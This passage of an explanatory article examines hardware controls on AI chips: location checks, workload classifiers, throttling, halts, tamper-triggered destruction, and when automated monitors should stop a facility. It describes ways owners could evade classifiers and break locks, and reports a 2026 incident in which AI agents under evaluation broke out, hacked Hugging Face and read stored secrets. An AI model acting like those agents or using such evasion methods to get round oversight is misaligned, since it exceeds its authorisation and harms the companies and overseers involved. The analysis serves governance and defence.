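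Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so the circle's radius is usually much larger than the true distance. Some methods correct for this by estimating the distance from typical internet delays. These estimates are more precise but less secure, because an owner with a private fibre line could shorten the delay and make the chip appear closer than it is. Placing landmark servers near major data centres is a safer way to improve precision. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that 100 to 500 servers would be needed worldwide, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

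Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google. Petrie and colleagues add that the chip could do the timing itself, without identifying itself to the server, then report only that it is in a permitted area. All versions depend on the private key staying inside the chip. If an owner extracted the key, another device could respond from the approved address.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence measures

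Nvidia already sells chips that can report much of this information and now offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects it. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge, for data centres with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into a description of each machine, which the program collects once or when something changes, and ongoing measurements.

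Nvidia lists the service's measurements under what appears to be an earlier name for it. They include power, temperature, how busy the chip is, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, and the reasons for any slowdown. The service also keeps an inventory of the chips and uses attestation to check that their firmware is genuine. These readings help an operator find a failing part or an idle server. They show how heavily the chips are being used, but a regulator would need further analysis to work out what the chips were computing.

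Before the launch, an Nvidia official told reporters that the software could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to the broadcaster TRT World. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which websites use to guess where a visitor is. But customers choose whether to install the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that this may limit its use against smugglers. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

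### Telling training from other work

A rule that restricts training but permits inference (running a finished model) needs a way to tell them apart. On a single chip, both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, as do many scientific simulations. Heavy traffic between chips doesn't prove that they are training a model, because large models also need several chips for inference. Some training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers, and the developer then adjusts it according to how good they were.

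The differences appear in the pattern over time. During training, chips usually run at a steady high load, exchange data in regular bursts, and pause periodically to update the model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether these patterns can be detected from outside the chip. The researchers put a current-sensing coil on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.955 out of 1 across the three classes. The step that updates the model made training especially easy to recognise.

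This result is impressive for such a simple measurement, but it comes from one chip in a controlled setting. If the same error rate applied to the 29,000 chips in the earlier example, one reading of each would misclassify about 870 of them. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but a legitimate program that always resembles training could still be wrongly stopped every time it ran.

Owners may also disguise their work, and researchers have begun to test classifiers against this. In the power study, researchers tried four ways of making training look like inference, in 680 further recordings. For each disguise, they trained the detector on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of training for three of the four disguises, but an owner needs only one that works. The catch rate also does not measure false alarms, and a detector tuned to catch more disguised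 training may flag more genuine inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that the chip's own software already provides, so it needed no extra equipment. It reports high accuracy on a dataset of 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 that did not involve machine learning. But an owner can falsify or replay these readings, a weakness the power study was designed to avoid. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that remain useful even if the owner controls the firmware. It measures timing and memory delays to estimate how heavily a chip is in use, a more modest goal than identifying the job.

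An owner who has a copy of the classifier can keep altering a forbidden workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for the owner of a wrongly stopped chip to challenge the result. *Technical Options* suggests storing usage logs and checking them again whenever the classifier improves, so that a disguised workload that passes at first may be detected later. This would deter owners who fear being caught, but it would not stop the run in progress.

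Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips to make large-scale training impractical, a method that depends less on interpretation. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Users would barely notice the slow link, because a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes. But in ordinary distributed training, each group of chips has to share its adjustments to the model, which takes 200 gigabytes per exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. A chip or network card can cap the data rate without classifying anything. However, the cap would also block large scientific simulations that need fast links, and it becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

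### Why a compute threshold loses meaning

A fixed compute threshold becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, even if chips count operations perfectly. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^25, which about 7,200 chips could perform in the same hundred days. The flexHEG log would correctly record a total well below the limit. The regulator could lower the limit to keep up, but the limit would then cover more and more ordinary projects.

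The growing use of inference also weakens the threshold, because many models give better answers if they generate more intermediate reasoning first, and this adds nothing to the training total. Scher and Thiergart chose initial training as their example and accept that future agreements may have to focus on inference or later stages of training instead.

A cap on total inference would be a poor substitute. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters that gave a billion answers a day, each a thousand tokens long, would reach 10^26 operations in 500 days. Those answers might all be recipes and homework help, while a much smaller amount of inference could be used to plan a cyberattack.

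## Slowing, halting and disabling chips, and which of these can be undone

A full stop is only one possible response when a licence runs out or a meter passes its limit. The table lists the main responses in rough order of severity. The last row, a power cut to a whole facility, is included for comparison, since a government could order one today without any special chips.

| Response | Typical trigger | What it stops | What restoration requires |
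|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Use is close to a limit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap on links between chips | A connection outside the approved group | Fast exchange with other chips | A new signed list of approved chips |
| Throttling | A signed command or an expired licence | Part of the chip's speed, sometimes nearly all | A signed command or a new licence |
| Refusal of new jobs | A missing approval | Work that has not begun | The approval |
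| Halt after saving work | An allowance that is almost used up | All work, after a short delay | A new licence, then a restart from the saved state |
| Immediate halt | An allowance of zero | All work at once | A new licence, then a restart from the last save |
| Remote disablement | A command from an authority | All work, once the command arrives | A release from the authority |
| Permanent destruction | Physical tampering | The chip, for good | A replacement chip |
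| Facility power cut | A human order | Everything in the building | Power, a restart of every machine, and possibly new licences |

The order is approximate because how strongly a response is applied matters as much as its type. Most owners would probably rather have a chip that finishes its current job and then accepts no new ones than a chip that runs every job at 1% of normal speed.

### Warnings and slower links

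A warning places almost no burden on an honest owner. According to Ansari's summary, Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A licensed chip could similarly send a warning when a tenth of its licence period was left. With a 6.8-day licence, the owner would then have about 16 hours to find out why the renewal had not arrived.

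A cap on the data speed of links between chips lets each chip compute at full speed but makes it hard to combine many chips into one large machine. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. If a whole group shared one link at that speed, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier training example would take more than three minutes. An H100's fast links could carry it in under a quarter of a second.

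Scher and Thiergart think such a cap needs only minor changes to existing technology if inspectors have physical access to the chips. Ansari considers limits on a cluster's external network achievable in the near term, but considers caps inside the chip speculative. He also notes that nobody has worked out what limit would prevent frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

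Lifting a cap is easy. In one version of flexHEG, the sealed-enclosure design, each chip's guarantee processor needs an outside system's permission to exchange encryption keys with other chips. The permission can include a limit on bandwidth or time. To restore the links, the outside system approves a longer list of chips, and the chips then reconnect.

### What the Princeton team simulated

The most detailed work on throttling is the Princeton study by Ma, Forzani and their colleagues, published in July 2026. They wanted a response that an authority could strengthen gradually as its suspicion grew, since it will often be unsure whether an AI system is misbehaving. They simulated an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, cycle by cycle, and ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of inference, in sizes taken from three published models. They tried ten controls, each of which cut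 a resource to as little as an eighth of its normal level or made a delay up to eight times longer.

Most of the controls act on memory. The L2 cache is a small, fast memory that all of the chip's cores share, and it saves them from going to the much larger but slower main memory. Each core also has its own scratch space, which is confusingly called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. The team chose four controls for closer study:

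| Control, at its strongest setting | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

Most of the added circuitry for the L2 delay holds requests while they wait. Each of the cache's 40 sections needs a 256-bit buffer and an 11-bit counter, for a total of (256 + 11) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each. That number is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

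The cache-size and delay controls have opposite effects because a language model works in two phases. In the first, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip multiplies large matrices and uses the same data many times, so with a smaller cache it has to fetch that data repeatedly from main memory. A longer delay does little harm in this phase because the chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits.

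The model then generates its answer one token at a time. Each step needs a lot of data but little arithmetic, and the chip reuses little of what is in the cache, so shrinking the cache makes almost no difference. But a longer delay in fetching data adds almost directly to the time each token takes, because the chip has too little other work to do while it waits.

Suppose a request takes one second of prompt processing and nine seconds of generation. An 80% loss of performance makes a phase take five times as long. The smaller cache slows prompt processing by this much, so the request takes about 14 seconds. The longer delay slows generation instead, so the request takes about 46. An authority that did not know what a chip was doing would need both controls. The team found that two controls together usually slow a chip by less than the product of their separate effects, because one bottleneck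 hides some of the other's effect.

Owners might be able to weaken a control that is used on its own. In the simulations, the L2 delay worked well on small batches of requests and the other three controls worked well on large ones, with the change occurring at a batch size of roughly 512 to 1,024. An owner whose chip had only the delay control could probably recover some speed by grouping more requests into each batch. Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot get around their controls, because the code they tested already adapts to the hardware and leaves little to optimise. Their argument is more convincing for the controls in combination than for any one of them.

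The team also ran six programs unrelated to language models. The memory controls slowed these much less than the AI work, apart from one simulation program that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. A memory throttle can therefore restrict AI work on a chip more selectively than a halt, which stops every program.

All four controls change setting in one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. Prompt processing settles within about 5,000 cycles when the throttle limits shared memory, and within about 80,000 when it shrinks the L2 cache, because old data remains usable there until new data replaces it. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, the slower figure is

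80,000 ÷ (1.41 × 10^9) ≈ 57 microseconds.

The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which is almost 900 times too long and appears to be a slip in the units.

The team measured the workloads' resource use on a real A100 but only simulated the controls. For the longest calculations, they simulated the first two billion instructions and extrapolated. They left out detection, and they tested inference, not training. Training also involves large matrix multiplications like those in prompt processing, so a smaller cache would probably slow it, but the simulations did not cover the other steps of training or the traffic between thousands of chips. Even if the 80% loss carried over to training, an owner with five times as many chips could make up for it, so throttling at that level would slow a large developer without stopping it.

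### RAND's fallback to 1%

RAND's offline licensing scheme slows chips much more, cutting them to 1% of their performance when a licence expires. At that speed, the hundred-day training run on 29,000 chips in the earlier example would take 27 years, so for a developer in the middle of a large run the effect is about the same as a halt.

For an owner whose licence renewal has got lost, a slowed chip is clearly better than one that does nothing, because the owner can still save a job, find out what went wrong and install a new licence. Copying the 80 gigabytes in an H100's memory over its ordinary network connection takes about 0.6 seconds at full speed, or about a minute if the connection also slows to 1%. Very light uses might continue too, such as a small model that answers an occasional question.

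### Refusing jobs and halting them

A rule could also let current work continue and block only new jobs. Ansari describes several proposals in which a large training run could not begin until every required party had signed for it. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party doesn't reply. The chip would also need a definition of a new job, because otherwise an owner could start one program and feed it fresh work for months. Approvals that expire after a set time would close this gap, but the rule would then work as a licence that has to be renewed for current work to continue.

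Before a planned halt, the developer needs time to save a checkpoint. This is a copy of a training run's state, including the model's current weights, from which the run can resume. Developers save checkpoints regularly because machines fail. A chip cannot save one by itself, because the state of a large run is spread over thousands of chips and the developer's software determines what to save. The chip can only send a warning and keep running for a fixed time.

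That grace period can be short. A model with 100 billion parameters might need a 1.6-terabyte checkpoint, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the values that the training algorithm keeps with them. Storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second would save it in 16 seconds. Five minutes would be ample, and would add only about 0.003% to the computing in a hundred-day run. A regulator would have little reason to refuse this, unless the next few minutes of computing were dangerous.

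The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would halt a chip immediately. Each block counts only its own operations, so the blocks on a chip may not all use up their allowances at the same moment, and the chip could produce wrong results for a short time before it stopped completely. A checkpoint saved during that time might be corrupt, so a developer would be safer going back to an earlier one.

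Halting one chip can stall a whole training run. In ordinary large-scale training, every chip waits for the others at each step. If 1 of 29,000 chips fails to renew its licence and halts, the other 28,999 stand idle until the developer replaces it and restarts the run.

Cutting power to a whole facility is much less precise. It stops the AI chips, but also the storage, the cooling and every unrelated customer's work, and the chips lose what was in their working memory. If the site has batteries or generators, cutting the grid supply may not stop the chips. When the power returns, chips with security blocks also need new licences.

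### Disabling a chip by command

Remote disablement, unlike a licence lapse, lets the authority choose when to disable a chip, but the command has to reach the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, defines a kill switch as something that could deactivate GPUs remotely. It distinguishes this from the location-checking software it proposes, which it says could not change a chip's performance even if the chip had moved.

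Other proposals would link locating chips with disabling them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government could use reliable location reports to find and deactivate smuggled chips in countries under export controls. Ansari describes region locking, in which a chip loses functions if nobody can verify where it is. Region locking needs no command, so it would also restrict a disconnected chip, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

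Ansari objects to remote disablement mainly because whoever could send the command would have leverage over every country that used the chips, which many governments would not accept. He reasonably applies the same objection to withheld licences, since a country would lose its computing either way.

Remote disablement is reversible only if engineers design the release as carefully as the stop. The chip must stay disabled after a restart, or the owner could clear the order by switching the power off and on. The circuits that receive and check the release must also keep working while the rest of the chip is disabled. If a bad firmware update broke those circuits, a stop meant to be temporary could last until someone repaired the chip, or could be permanent.

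### What comes back after a stop

A response can be reversible in one respect and not in others. After a stop, the chip, the computation it was doing, and the people who relied on the service may all need to recover, and the lost time may need to be made up.

Every response in the table except destruction leaves the chip itself in working order, provided the release mechanism works. This is what "reversible" means in most of the technical literature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, for example, lists non-destructive control of a chip among its design goals.

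The interrupted computation is recoverable if there is a good checkpoint. Suppose that a developer saves one every hour and an immediate halt comes at a random moment. On average, half an hour of work is lost, and the chips can do it again. The total delay is

D = S + R + C ÷ 2,

where S is the length of the stop, R the time needed to restart, and C the time between checkpoints. If the stop lasts three days and the restart takes an hour, D is 73.5 hours. Saving every ten minutes would reduce that to about 73.1. Checkpoints protect the computation very well, but they have almost no effect on the lost time, which depends on how long people take to lift the stop.

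Protecting the computation can also weaken enforcement. Because a checkpoint is only data, an owner whose chips have stopped might copy it to chips without the control and continue there. But checkpoints can also help inspectors check how the owner trained the model. Ansari describes proposals in which firmware regularly saves copies of the weights and records a fingerprint of each for this purpose.

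No one can restore the time lost to enforcement, though an authority could compensate for it by paying money or extending a deadline. The delay may be harmless for a research project, but a company in a close race with a competitor could lose the market.

Harm to people who relied on the service is the most serious of the four, and it comes mostly from stopping inference, where training checkpoints don't help. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if AI runs essential services, successful attacks on the computing infrastructure could do significant harm. A false stop could do the same kind of harm without an attack. If a hospital uses an AI system to pick out urgent scans and the system stops for six hours, the chips will be undamaged and staff can submit the scans again, but a patient whose stroke went unnoticed in that time may not recover.

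A throttle can have similar effects. If a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 500, a throttle that removes 80% of its capacity leaves it able to answer only 200, and the queue grows by 300 requests every second. After an hour, 1.08 million requests are waiting. When the chips return to full speed, the service can clear 500 of these a second while keeping up with new requests, so the backlog takes another 36 minutes to clear. If the service received only 100 requests a second, no such backlog would form, though answers would take longer. The harm from the same throttle therefore depends on how busy the service was, which the chip's own controls do not measure.

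### Why flexHEG may destroy a chip

FlexHEG is meant to enforce its ordinary rules without damaging the device, but physical tampering is an exception. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, treats it as essential that nobody can bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable.

The reason is that a lock works only while the parts that enforce it are intact. An owner who opened the enclosure and disconnected the guarantee processor would have an ordinary AI chip. The device therefore has to act before the attacker reaches that processor. *Technical Options* describes three ways to destroy the chip:

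- Capacitors inside the enclosure release a surge of voltage into critical parts. Engineers could add these to existing designs without changing the main chip.
- The chip permanently connects thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that start out open. These have to be part of the chip from the beginning.
- A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental of the three.

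If the aim is only to check what an owner has done, *Technical Options* considers it enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, because an owner who wants to cheat secretly will fear discovery. Destruction is needed for owners who don't mind being caught, such as a government that leaves a treaty, expels the inspectors and opens the enclosures openly. Without destruction, that government could break a promise about its future use of the chips whenever it chose.

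The disadvantage is that a false alarm also destroys the chip. *Technical Options* says false alarms must be rare, but it also proposes a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one. Each additional sensor adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 100,000 chips had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, the owner would lose about ten chips annually, which is tolerable. But the sensors may measure temperature, how fast it changes, and irregularities in voltage, so a cooling failure or power surge that affects a whole room could destroy thousands of chips that nobody had tampered with.

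### A lock in place of destruction

A device could lock the chip after an alarm instead of destroying it, and only an authorised centre could make the chip usable again. *Technical Options* describes the main components of such a lock, though it does not propose using one in place of destruction. The wall of the enclosure would contain a conductive mesh, and the device would calculate a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. The chip would need that key to decrypt its firmware or other settings it cannot run without. Cutting through the mesh would change those properties, so the device could no longer calculate the key.

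After a false alarm, the centre could inspect the chip and install new secrets, a step called re-provisioning. If the enclosure was intact, the chip would return to full use without repair, so the response would be reversible. If someone had opened the enclosure, the centre would have to fit a new one, but the owner would still have a working chip. Either way, the owner might lose weeks of use while the chip was away.

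The lock would be weaker than destruction in several ways. *Technical Options* points out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock every chip of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Calculating the key from the mesh may also take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would also need active sensors. Attackers could also bribe or deceive staff at the re-provisioning centre into approving an opened chip as a false alarm.

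The biggest drawback of locking a chip after a failed break-in, rather than destroying it, is that attackers could practise. Suppose a method of opening the enclosure works once in a hundred attempts. An attacker would use up about 100 chips on average before the first success if each failure destroyed the chip, but might be able to keep working on the same one if each failure only locked it.

Part of this security could come from the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests adding detectors to the security blocks to reset the allowance to zero if someone attempts a voltage or laser attack. The chip would then stop until it received new licences. Because thousands of blocks would enforce the stop, and the main type of block stores only a public key, no single piece of leaked firmware would unlock everything. But this would work only in new chips, and an attacker could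 still try again without losing the chip.

The choice between locking a chip and permanently destroying it therefore depends on whether inspectors can reach it. CNAS (2024) suggested that tamper evidence could be enough where people can occasionally inspect the hardware. There, a lock is secure enough and avoids permanent losses from false alarms. Permanent destruction is easier to justify for chips in a country that might shut inspectors out. Even then, the triggers should respond to a breached enclosure and not to a rise in room temperature.

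## What a machine may decide alone: the value of speed and the cost of error

A regulator could choose among three kinds of trigger for the responses described so far. Under a fixed rule, a chip stops when a number reaches a set value, as happens in a licence lapse. A stopping monitor is an AI system that looks for breaches and can order a temporary stop without human approval. An alerting monitor looks for the same breaches but can only notify a person, who decides whether to order a stop.

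### What each trigger could get wrong

A monitor may malfunction, or a hacker, a corrupt insider or another AI system may have taken control of it. The damage it could then do depends on what it has the power to order.

| Trigger | Delay once someone or something notices a breach | Worst result of a faulty monitor | Worst result of a captured monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Until the allowance runs out | Officials grant or refuse licences on bad information | The same, on purpose |
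| Stopping monitor | Seconds | False stops, possibly on every covered chip | Every covered chip stops at once, or a favoured violator never stops |
| Alerting monitor | Minutes to days | Missed breaches, or more alerts than people can read | Silence about a breach, or false evidence that leads people to order a stop |

A fixed rule gives a monitor the least influence, because the chip only compares numbers. A captured monitor could still mislead the officials who grant licences. But even if those officials refused every owner a licence, the chips would stop over several days as their allowances ran out, so someone would have time to notice.

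The main weakness of fixed rules is that they cover so little. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a rule based on quantity, in which hardware could automatically shut down large clusters that exceed a threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a rule against *dangerous* computing would need a program that can recognise danger from technical information alone, and doubt that this is entirely feasible. They also note that a state might secretly find a way to free its own chips from binding rules, then refuse to sign any change to those rules, leaving its rivals bound by them.

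A stopping monitor can cover more kinds of breach, but its errors can affect far more chips. Ma and Forzani mention two places to put one. A classifier on the chip could monitor the model's behaviour, which would leave no outside connection to attack but would depend on progress in understanding what happens inside AI models. Or an outside authority could send a signed trigger, which an AI system or a hostile owner might try to block. On-chip classifiers would probably all be the same, so they would make the same mistakes. Whoever controlled an outside monitor could stop every chip it could reach. Limiting each stop to a day would limit how long the damage lasted, but not how many chips were affected.

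An alerting monitor can't stop a chip, but it can overwhelm the people who decide whether to stop one. If it raised 50 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check properly, the team would need 25 hours of work a day to check them all. A team without enough staff would probably start approving alerts without reading them, and the monitor would then in effect be stopping chips itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, similarly argues that asking people to approve every action can catch fewer errors than letting the machine act within set bounds and auditing a sample.

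The same paper lists the circumstances that justify more autonomy:

- the action is reversible;
- there is an independent way to check whether the machine was right, and someone has measured how well it works;
- the decision has to come sooner than a competent reviewer could make it;
- there are too many decisions for people to consider each one properly;
- delay helps the adversary.

A temporary stop is mostly reversible, and delay usually helps a violator. But nobody has measured how well an independent check on a compute monitor works in real use, and whether a human has time to review the case depends on the breach.

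### How quickly a breach unfolds

A large training run is slow. If a regulator refuses to renew a weekly licence during a 100-day run, and the owner has no spare licences, the chips halt within seven days, or 7% of the run. An automatic stop would prevent up to a week of further training, but the developer wouldn't have a finished model either way. Speed matters more on bigger clusters, which finish the same run sooner.

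An intrusion into a computer network can be over in hours or days. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report, about 44 hours passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the removal of its source code. The table compares that intrusion with a 100-day training run.

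| Time from the start of the breach to the stop | Share of a 44-hour intrusion still to come | Share of a 100-day run still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.5 hours | 87% | 99.8% |
| 7 days | None | 93% |
| 9 days | None | 91% |

A weekly licence would therefore have been a poor defence against the intrusion, even if a regulator had noticed it at once and refused all renewals. If licences expired at random times during the week, only about a quarter of the chips would have stopped within 44 hours.

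Other ways for a government to stop a data centre are also slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If the company did not cooperate, they would realistically have to go through the courts. In two recent cases, on-site backup power also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and a two-day intrusion would be over long before that deadline.

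Speed would matter most if a violator could do something decisive before anyone could respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered this risk for agreements that rely on near-real-time checks instead of automatic enforcement. They concluded that, to outpace a response, the decisive step might have to take only hours, which they did not find particularly plausible. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can now seriously harm a company within two days. That is far from giving one country a decisive advantage over another, but AI systems have improved enough since 2025 that the estimate is worth revisiting.

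### What the Hugging Face incident shows about detection

The total delay is the time needed to detect a breach, decide what to do and carry out the stop:

total delay = detection + decision + stopping.

A faster switch shortens only the last part, and automating the decision shortens only the middle one. At OpenAI, most of the delay came from detection:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the evaluation |
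| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributes the break-in to its own agents |

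OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Halting every chip in OpenAI's data centres within a microsecond of that conclusion would have made no difference to the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. The amount of data may have been part of the reason. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices who say that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with what its tests produce.

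A faster decision would have helped a little on 19 July. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops, and during that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, from one of OpenAI's own systems. A monitor that could trigger stops itself might have prevented some of that. Its effect on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is less clear. A temporary stop would have interrupted the evaluation, but the staff who saw no need to stop it would probably have let it resume.

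According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts through security data flagged a compromise of the company's systems, and staff then closed off the attackers' access. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that its staff could have responded faster.

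Since the incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim needs independent testing, because OpenAI is assessing its own monitor against an incident it already knew about. But if the claim is right, a human response as slow as the one on 19 July would have been fast enough, and better detection would have helped more than an automatic stop.

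The incident is useful here for its timing. Chip controls would not have caught it, because OpenAI had authorised the evaluation and licensed chips would have run it as usual. No compute limit was at issue, and an operation count would have looked normal throughout.

### How sure a monitor has to be

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that legislators want kill switches for AI while it remains unclear who triggers them, what they shut off and when that is justified. Decision theory offers a simple way to approach the question of when. Let

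- p be the probability that the facility is in breach,
- C the cost of a false stop, and
- D the harm that a correct stop prevents.

If the monitor stops the facility, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because the stop is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × D. Stopping is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + D).

Suppose D is $1 billion and the facility has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. A false stop that lasts a day costs

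100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million,

so the threshold is 4.8 ÷ 1,004.8, or about 0.5%. A monitor should pause the facility even if it is 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

If the response destroys the chips, at $30,000 each, a mistake costs $3 billion, and the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Reversibility therefore reduces the certainty required by a factor of about 150, which is the best argument for letting a machine order a pause but not a permanent penalty.

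The formula assigns no cost to a correct stop. This makes almost no difference for a pause, but it matters a great deal for destruction, because a violator's chips are also worth $3 billion and someone else could have used them. If their value counts as a loss, destroying them to prevent $1 billion of harm is never worthwhile.

D is also much harder to estimate than C. If D is $1 trillion, the threshold for destruction falls to 0.3%, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any response. Comparing destruction with a pause instead of with doing nothing avoids this problem. If a pause would hold, it prevents the same catastrophe at a tiny fraction of the cost. Destruction is justified only by the extra harm it prevents, for example if the owner is about to break the lock.

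People should choose the values behind a threshold, even if a machine can apply it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws on administrative law, takes a similar view of the thresholds at which AI companies evaluate their systems for risk. An AI system could do much of the research, but an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the proposed threshold. The paper adds that access to compute may one day be essential to modern life, and that users may need enforceable rights against anyone who tries to withdraw it. C would then be much higher than the rent on the chips.

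Throttling is an alternative to a pause when the evidence is unclear, and Ma and Forzani argue that slowing a chip allows time for an investigation. If the agents' speed had depended entirely on their chips, an 80% loss of performance would have stretched the 44-hour intrusion to about nine days. But in the example above, throttling this much would still cost $3.84 million a day, only a fifth less than a pause, and the breach would continue. Throttling makes more sense where stopping a service would do much more harm than slowing it.

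### Why most stops would be false

Violations of compute limits may be very rare, and then even an accurate monitor will mostly stop honest owners. Suppose there are 10,000 facilities and five of them are in breach. The monitor detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. On average, it orders

- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct stops, and
- 9,995 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false stops.

About 9% of the stops (4.75 of about 54.7) are correct, which is far above the 0.5% threshold for a one-day pause and far below the 75% threshold for destruction. If every facility were as large as the one in the example, the 50 false pauses would cost $240 million and the correct ones would prevent $4.75 billion of harm. Destroying the chips in the same 50 facilities would cost $150 billion. Few real facilities have 100,000 chips, but the comparison depends on the ratio of C to D, so it would be the same for smaller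 facilities that could do proportionally less harm.

The monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 6,300 to justify destruction on these figures. The power-measurement classifier described earlier, which was 97% accurate in a laboratory, falls far short of that.

The case for a pause is less sensitive to the assumptions. A pause would still break even if each false stop cost $95 million, about 20 times the rent. That margin allows for some harm to customers, but the harm from cutting off a hospital or a payment system could exceed it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, who warns of disruption and economic harm if a kill switch is triggered too aggressively or without clear standards. To limit such harm, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping important computing unrelated to AI out of AI data centres,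 so that an emergency shutdown doesn't stop it.

Another way to reduce false stops is to let the machine act only where its error rate is known to be low. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested a version of this in content moderation, where an AI system applied the rules of many online communities. The system could enforce rules automatically only in communities where it had made at least 25 decisions and had scored well on measures of how defensible and how ambiguous those decisions were. The share of indefensible decisions among the automatic ones fell from 5.66% to 2.72%, and the machine still handled 78.6% of all decisions. The rest went to human reviewers, who may also make mistakes.

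A compute regulator could quite easily use this method to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate, because it would have thousands of honest facilities to test the monitor on. Measuring the detection rate would be much harder. With only five violators, a regulator could not tell a monitor that catches 95% of them from one that catches 70%. It would have to stage violations, and real violators might behave differently.

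### Frequent stops, shared errors and escalation

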